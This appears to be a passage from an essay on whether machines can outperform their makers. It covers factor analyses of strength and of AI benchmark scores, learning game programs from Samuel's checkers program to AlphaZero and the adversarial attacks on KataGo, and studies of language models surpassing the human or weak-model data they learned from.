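- Explosive strength is the ability to put maximum energy into a single burst, as in jumping or sprinting.
- Trunk strength is mainly the strength of the abdominal muscles.

Hand grip had a loading of 0.72 on static strength but only 0.09 on dynamic strength. Chin-ups had a loading of 0.81 on dynamic strength and almost none on static strength. Heavier recruits tended to do better on static tests and worse on dynamic ones, because they had to lift their own weight in a chin-up.

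The denial of any general factor was too strong, however. Fleishman and colleagues used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so anything the four kinds of strength had in common could not appear as a correlation between them. Before they applied this method, their largest factor was associated with better performance on all 30 tests. The squares of its loadings average about 0.3, so it accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variance. This looks like a weaker version of the general factor that psychologists find in mental tests.

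Vickers, in *Construct Validity of Physical Fitness Tests*, later combined results from 85 groups of people and allowed the factors to correlate. Different measures of maximum strength correlated strongly, at 0.76 to 0.85. Strength, power and muscular endurance correlated only moderately with each other, at 0.45 to 0.69. Muscular strength and the endurance of the heart and lungs correlated at just 0.09, so a strong person is hardly more likely than anyone else to be a good distance runner.

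The apparent size of the general factor depends on how varied the tests are. *Endurance tests capture complementary dimensions of physical performance* covers only six tests, and one factor accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in men and 71 per cent in women. Even among these tests, running and rowing were partly separate. In *Associations Between Executive Functions and Physical Fitness in Preschool Children*, a single fitness factor fitted the scores of 261 children badly, while two factors with a correlation of 0.58 fitted them well.

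This evidence suggests that human strength is, if anything, less of a single quantity than human intelligence, so it is hard to reject the argument from strength merely because intelligence has several dimensions. A bulldozer cannot do chin-ups, but people still call it stronger than its makers because it exerts more force and delivers more power, both of which are easy to specify.

Fleishman and colleagues tentatively compared their three main kinds of strength with an engineer's force, energy and power. Machines can also rank differently on these. A person with a hand-worked hydraulic jack can lift a 10-tonne lorry that a motorcycle could not move, although the motorcycle's engine has hundreds of times the power of the person's arm. So even a claim that one machine is stronger than another may need to specify the kind of strength. Machines as a class exceed people in force, energy and power,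 which is enough for the argument's first premise.

### Correlations between AI systems

Ilić and Gignac did an early study of whether language models' scores on different tests rise together. In March 2024, they downloaded 3,862 entries from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reduced them to 591 reasonably distinct ones. The results covered 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, both well above the figures for people.

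The tests partly explain the high correlations. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more with each other, so they were practically one test. Still, verbal tests in people have average correlations of only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow choice of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

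A more serious problem is that models differ in size, age and training. In a school with pupils from 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are highly correlated because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. The same can happen with models. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but each year's models are better at both. If the yearly averages are spread twice as widely as the models within a year, the correlation across all years will be 0.8.

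Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. If the relation is a straight line, size accounts for about 29 per cent of the differences in general ability, and holding it constant would lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67. Size alone is therefore not enough to explain why the scores rise together. But they did not examine the amount or quality of the text each model had learned from, and models trained on more of everything would improve at everything. They also left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, as when a pupil does better because of more study.

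Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this kind of agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve converts a model's index value into its expected score. When Epoch AI compared benchmark rankings, it found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. It cautioned that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

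Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how AI models' benchmark scores differ in ways a single number doesn't capture. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than it was. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. This first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight.

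Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark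 for an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. Such a benchmark is difficult to design because outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

Either way, machines could go on improving at nearly everything. But if the link between different mental abilities is contingent, machines would surpass people only at tasks for which somebody had found and paid for suitable training.

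### Uneven profiles

A strong general factor among models does not mean that they compare equally well with people on every ability. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities there are. Even if every model were excellent at law and hopeless at remembering what happened last week, the models that were better at law could still be better at remembering.

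Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models in ten areas drawn from a standard theory of human abilities. Each area is worth 10 points, so a model scores 100 per cent only if it meets the adult standard in all ten.

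| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in every area and better in seven, which fits the factor studies' finding that abilities rise together. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. An area where every model scores zero can't affect the correlations between areas, so a factor analysis of these models would miss their worst weakness.

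The total also depends on how the points are combined. Adding them lets a high score in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, which is another kind of average, GPT-5 would have scored zero. No area can earn more than 10 points, so the total cannot show how far a machine surpasses people in any area. The areas come from tests of human beings, so they also leave out abilities that people lack. LeCun would call this a bias towards one specialised kind of mind.

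*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls ability profiles like GPT-5's "jagged" and argues that a system with such a profile fails the standard of the well-educated adult, which requires matching that adult across the full range of abilities. This is a fair assessment of the systems of 2025, but it doesn't cover their successors, which may have filled some of the gaps.

The leading models of 2026 are still uneven in ways that a single score hides. Jaeho Lee's breakdown of Epoch's index shows GPT-6 Astra with a record in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, the same pattern as the Claudiness of the year before. This suggests that the unevenness reflects what the two companies choose to work on and is not an accident of one release. METR's finding that models do worse where success is harder to check is also roughly what one would expect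 in a contingent world, because developers can most easily train a model on tasks where a program can check its answers.

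## Game programs that outplay their authors

Games are a good way to test whether people can build a machine more skilled than themselves at a particular task, because it is easy to check who won. In 1952, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. In 1959, Samuel reported that a computer could be programmed to learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program.

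### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after 8 or 10 hours of play. His program usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and assumed that each side would pick the moves that were best for it. The score was a weighted sum:

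score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each term t measured a feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each weight w set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied the rules, the piece advantage and a list of 38 other terms. The program chose which 16 of these to use at a time and what weights to give them. It also had to learn whether each feature was good or bad.

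The program corrected its weights by looking ahead, which gave a better judgement of a position than its original score. Suppose it scored a position at 5, and a look-ahead on its next turn gave 9. The earlier score was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. It also recorded how well each term agreed with these corrections. If a term repeatedly came last, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

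The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a set of weights that no small change could improve.

In the first test, Alpha played extremely badly for seven games. After 21 games, some fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and after 28 it was close to what Samuel called a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, and opponents who played badly often misled it. Years later, in the follow-up *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that a much improved version was "still unable to outplay checker masters", a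 much higher standard than outplaying its author.

Nearly all the program's concepts came from Samuel, who could find no satisfactory way for it to invent terms of its own. But he could not have supplied the right weights, because he did not know them. He did supply the aim, and he wrote that if he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have learned to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers. This fits what he told Wiener a year later, that a machine's intentions come from its programmer.

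### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote a backgammon program called TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that dice make it impractical to look far ahead. There are 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by about 420, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. The program had to be good at judging positions instead.

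It used a neural network, which turns a description of the board into an estimate of the result by means of adjustable weights. The weights were random at first. The network chose the moves for both sides, and after each move the program shifted the weights to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one. If it gave White a 60 per cent chance before a move and 70 per cent after it, for example, it raised its estimate for the earlier position a little. In symbols,

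w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k, summed over k from 1 to t

where w is the set of weights and Y_t is the estimate at move t. The small number α keeps each change small. ∇Y_k shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction reaches back into the game.

A game program can learn from its own predictions because it corrects the last one in each game against the actual result. Its predictions for the last few positions can therefore become accurate first, and in later games they help correct its predictions for earlier positions.

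The first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while games between people take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on games between experts. To improve the program further, he added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so the full TD-Gammon relied partly on human knowledge of the game.

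The first version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, lost by 13 points over 51 games against some of the best players in the world. A later version lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. That version was still slightly weaker than the best humans, but it was almost certainly a better player than Tesauro.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one piece to a valuable point where the opponent may hit it. TD-Gammon instead split the two pieces at the far end of the board. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. The tournament results, which came from games between people, were better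 evidence for splitting than the analysis, which was not independent because TD-Gammon had produced it by playing out both choices against itself.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, taught itself. According to DeepMind (2017), it took only the black and white stones as input, without the hand-made features of earlier versions. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

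AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, training repeats these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, together with v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
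2. A search tries out possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. The network estimates the value of each new position, and the search averages these estimates.
3. The search tries the most promising moves most often. Each move's share of the tries, π, is usually a better guide than p, because it takes account of what happens next.
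4. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z.
5. The training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the error

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part of the error is small when the network predicted the result correctly. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the shares from the search. The last part discourages extreme values of θ.

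Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 30 per cent. The search finds that A loses a piece three moves later, so it uses only 25 per cent of its tries on A and 70 per cent on B. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those shares. In similar positions, the network now gives B the higher probability before any search begins, so the search can use its tries to find subtler mistakes. Improving the network therefore improves the search, which in turn gives the network better results to learn from. The rules of the game provide a check on this process, because they determine which moves are possible and who has won.

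In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two. Training was this fast largely because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed over two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against each of three opponents, with one minute per move.

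| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Some chess programmers complained that the fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind then played a longer match under fairer conditions and published the result in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which was still a clear lead but a smaller one than in the first match.

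AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them. This is some evidence against the idea that machines can surpass people only by doing the same thing faster. However, 80,000 positions a second is far more than any person can manage.

Stockfish evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had helped to design, but Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero no such features. One of those colleagues, Demis Hassabis, had been a chess master in his teens, but AlphaZero did not need his skill. During training, it came to play the 12 most common human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network, even though its training included no human games.

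DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, the goal of winning, the network design and the learning method. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

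If AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know, people might be able to learn them too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes for each position. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero's search had selected with others it had rejected, and looked for a direction in which the selected one scored higher at every move.

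The researchers then kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fitted grandmasters' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

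| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further out, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. If Black had not moved the pawn, the same sacrifice would have lost.

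The study was small and had no comparison group that tried both batches without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues also allow that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what a machine has discovered, as Deutsch would expect. The grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles, so they had not caught up with AlphaZero.

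### What playing better proves

Newer programs have since replaced all of these. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006, and since then people have had little reason to play serious matches against the best chess programs. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020, combining fast search with learned judgement. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, mentions that an open-source program based on AlphaZero was still competing at the highest level of computer chess. In Go, anyone can download KataGo, which learned by a similar method and plays far better than human professionals.

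However, KataGo has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised 2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This opponent played so badly that amateurs could beat it, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its best trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help.

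This matters for what "better" means, even within a single game. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score from the difference d between his rating and his opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AlphaZero's 60–40 result against AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. By the same formula, the program that beat KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it. But that program loses to amateurs, who normally have no chance against KataGo, so it should also be rated far below KataGo, and no single rating can describe all these results.

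Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program learning from self-play might explore only a narrow part of a game and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. He thought the dice protected backgammon programs from this by producing varied positions. KataGo's general strategy is excellent, but the ring positions were probably too rare in its own games for it to learn to handle them.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others, one of which trained the program against a series of new attackers. Some defences stopped the old attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

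Human champions may have similar undiscovered weaknesses, since nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a champion to look for them. But a champion who lost to the same trick several times would probably work out why, whereas KataGo does not learn between games unless somebody retrains it. People who know the trick can still beat KataGo, although it is better than people at Go by any ordinary standard.

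Success at games may not extend to other tasks. The historian Nathan Ensmenger argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that AI researchers hoped chess would do for them what the fruit fly had done for genetics. Deep search won tournaments, he writes, but produced few fundamental insights. AlphaZero is less open to this complaint, because it learned three different games with one method. However, it relied on a perfect simulation of each game, which allowed it unlimited practice. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade on a financial market might have only a fixed amount of past data.

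## Systems trained on human work that go beyond it

AlphaZero saw no human games, so its success does not settle whether a program that learns by copying people can surpass them. Language models start by copying people, because people wrote most of the text they learn to predict. It seems natural to think that a perfect copy of human writing could be no more intelligent than the writers.

### Predicting text and writing it

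In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it did. He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "10,403, 101, 103" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A language model such as GPT reads the line from left to right, so it has to factorise 10,403 to predict the primes that follow.

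Training favours a model that can do this. The usual penalty for a prediction, in bits, is

−log2 p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. There are 143 three-digit primes. A model that knows only that the next number is one of them, and gives them all equal chances, pays about 7.2 bits. A model that can factorise pays almost nothing. So the penalty goes on falling as the model gets better at factorising, and it does not level off at the ability of the person who wrote the list.

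Yudkowsky gives several more examples. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict the results section of their paper without running one. A writer may spend an hour on a few lines of verse that the model has to predict word by word. The model also has to predict people's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to play him, errors included, though she may be much less prone to error than he is.

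Some readers thought he went too far when he called the model's task "harder than being an actual human". One objected that nobody is perfect at being a human either, so the difficulty of that task also extends beyond human ability. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't refute the main argument that predicting text continues to reward improvement beyond the human level.

However, rewarding an ability does not guarantee that a model will acquire it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factorise large numbers. Lists of primes are a tiny part of what people write, so a model is penalised very little in training for failing to predict them. A model might also have an ability that it rarely shows. Given the first half of a beginner's essay, a good predictor will continue it as a beginner would. To get better work from the model, someone has to find a way to stop it imitating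 the beginner.

### Better chess from weak players' games

Changing how a model chooses among its predictions is sometimes enough for it to outperform the people whose work it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess website where people had played about a billion games in ten months of 2023. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a certain limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a view of the board or the rules.

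The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent under the Elo formula, which is close to the one Lichess uses. The model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

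The two successful models surpassed their sources only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks an unlikely option. If the model gives a move the probability p, its chance of playing that move at temperature τ is proportional to

p^(1/τ)

If the model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it plays them that often at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the chances become 66, 24 and 11 per cent, and at 0.1 it plays the first move more than 99 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 0.001, where the model almost always plays the most probable move.

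This improves play because different people make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges each decide cases correctly 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 such judges, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent. A model that imitates the judges at a temperature of 1 is right only 60 per cent of the time, because sampling an answer from it is like asking one judge at random. At a very low temperature, it gives the answer that most of the judges would give.

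Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every source is equally likely to have supplied each example, a model that simply imitates its sources cannot beat the best one, because its average score is the average of theirs. They also prove that a low temperature can help even with a single source. If a player knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, the player's most common move in each position is the right one.

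Voting cannot remove errors that all the judges share. If they all have the same misconception about a fifth of the cases, their majority vote will be right at most 80 per cent of the time, however many judges there are. When independent judges are each wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. For example, if three such judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

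Shared errors may also explain why the third model failed. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the stronger players' moves varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play roughly like 1500 players who slip often, but that slips do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. If so, 1500 players are held back by something most of them do not know, which a vote among them cannot supply.

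By Stockfish's estimate, a low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but most of this gain came from relatively few positions, presumably those where a weak player might blunder. A rating of 1500 is also that of an ordinary amateur. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only the removal of errors, and that this is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

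### Pooling what different people know

A model can also benefit from people knowing different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a large set of facts about fictional people and places that no model could have read about. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, had them write paragraphs about those facts, and trained a model on the paragraphs.

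In their test of voting, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made errors independently of the others. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any given question, while the other 80 were split among many possible wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. If the questions had been yes-or-no, the majority would nearly always have been wrong.

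Where most people share a misconception, a model can still learn the truth if those who know better write more about the subject. For example, suppose that 5 per cent of a town's residents are lawyers, and that everyone else believes the same myth about wills. If they all write about wills equally often, the myth wins by 95 to 5. If each lawyer writes about wills 30 times as often as anyone else, the truth wins by 150 to 95. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, a and b, the model can surpass both by this route only if

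E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how good an expert's answer to a question is, g is the probability that a text on that question came from that expert, and E is the average over questions. So the expert with the better answer has to be, on the whole, the one who writes more. In the experiments, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts. The model still reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

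Breadth of knowledge is probably the most familiar way in which chatbots outdo people. Abreu and colleagues mention one that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. But somebody already knew each thing it says.

The researchers therefore asked the model questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which company a woman works for, and another which city that company is in. The model had to name the city where her employer is. It was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a crude shortcut, such as always giving the most common answer of the right type. When it could write the intermediate step, it was right more than 60 per cent of the time, though this splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

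These scores are low for such easy reasoning, but the model was small, with a billion parameters. The result matters because much new knowledge comes from combining facts that different people already had. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering a skill that none of the sources had.

Voting, specialisation and combination all let a model surpass each individual it learned from, but they don't show that it could surpass those same people working together. A cryptographer and a lawyer, for example, can also combine what they know by talking to each other.

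### Students of weaker teachers

If people train a model by grading its answers and want it to become better than they are, they will eventually have to grade work beyond their own ability.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the human teacher. The experiment went like this:

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers. This was the teacher.
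2. The teacher answered new questions, making plenty of mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model on the teacher's answers. This was the student.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (large model with correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the comparison model 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the comparison model. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

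| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | often over 50% for the largest students |
| The same, with a reward for confidence | nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% with teachers close to the student's level |
| Predicting which of two replies people prefer | about 10% |

Student models outperformed the models that taught them in almost every case. The typical result for one student-teacher pair was about 25 per cent, and it rose when the student was rewarded for confidence, which made it readier to trust its own answer when the teacher disagreed. In chess, training in stages helped, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one.

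The students did so well because they had already learned a lot before the teacher's labels were introduced. A large model trained on a wide range of text can usually distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, for instance, and needs the labels only to identify this as the task. The teacher's mistakes are harder to learn because they fit no pattern the model has already learned. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

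Burns and colleagues point out that their large model had read text by people who could already do these tasks. An ability that nobody has displayed in writing might be harder to bring out. The comparison model also learned from correct answers that people could supply, so the experiment shows that a student model can surpass its teacher, not that a machine can surpass people. The worst result was in predicting which reply people prefer. That is the most worrying result for makers who want to train a superhuman model by marking its work, because companies use such predictions to turn human judgements into a reward.

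Later work supports the idea that the student's ability comes mostly from its earlier training on text. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 471 snapshots of two models with about 7 billion parameters, saved at different points while the models were learning to predict text. They trained the snapshots on labels from models with a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots did not outperform their teachers. Later ones did, and scores rose with further text training before levelling off.

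Yao and colleagues explain the levelling off with a simplified mathematical model of training. Their upper limit on the student's final error includes the term

2φ²/μ²

where φ is the size of the teacher's systematic bias, and μ is how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but further training on the same labels does not reduce it at all. The experiments covered only judgements of how helpful or harmless a reply is, so the pattern may be different for mathematics or programming.

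Other researchers also trace the limit to the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main constraints are the quality of the weak teacher and the training goal, and warns against training the student for too long. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct answers. The harm is greatest when the teacher is confidently wrong about unfamiliar kinds of questions, so the paper proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

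### Practice on answers a program can check

For some tasks, the makers do not have to judge the work, because a program can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, run code on test cases, or check a formal proof line by line. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Someone who could never factorise a 200-digit number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. Reinforcement learning can then reward a correct answer that none of the makers could have produced, which is what Ashby wanted from his amplifier.

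As with Ashby's random trials, a check is of little use if correct answers are too rare. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up, the problem will have to come up 125,000 times on average before the model receives its first reward.

It is therefore possible that this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is what happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by how many problems each could solve in k attempts. If a model has the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

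1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average in one attempt | Average in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly four times as good on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

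Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at one set of mathematical problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. On a difficult competition paper, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

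A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the original model had solved 25 of the hardest, and it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is practically impossible because the answer has to pass a series of tests.

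Models could solve a wider range of problems after learning from a stronger model's worked answers, but Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as people practised it, did not produce new ways of reasoning. They suggest that there may be too many possible sentences for a model to explore them the way AlphaZero explored chess. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

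*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different method does extend the range of problems a model can solve. The method first uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and finally uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Three families of models improved both when given one attempt at a problem and when given 256. This refutes the idea that training that includes reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do. It conflicts less with the work of Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new reasoning from a teacher.

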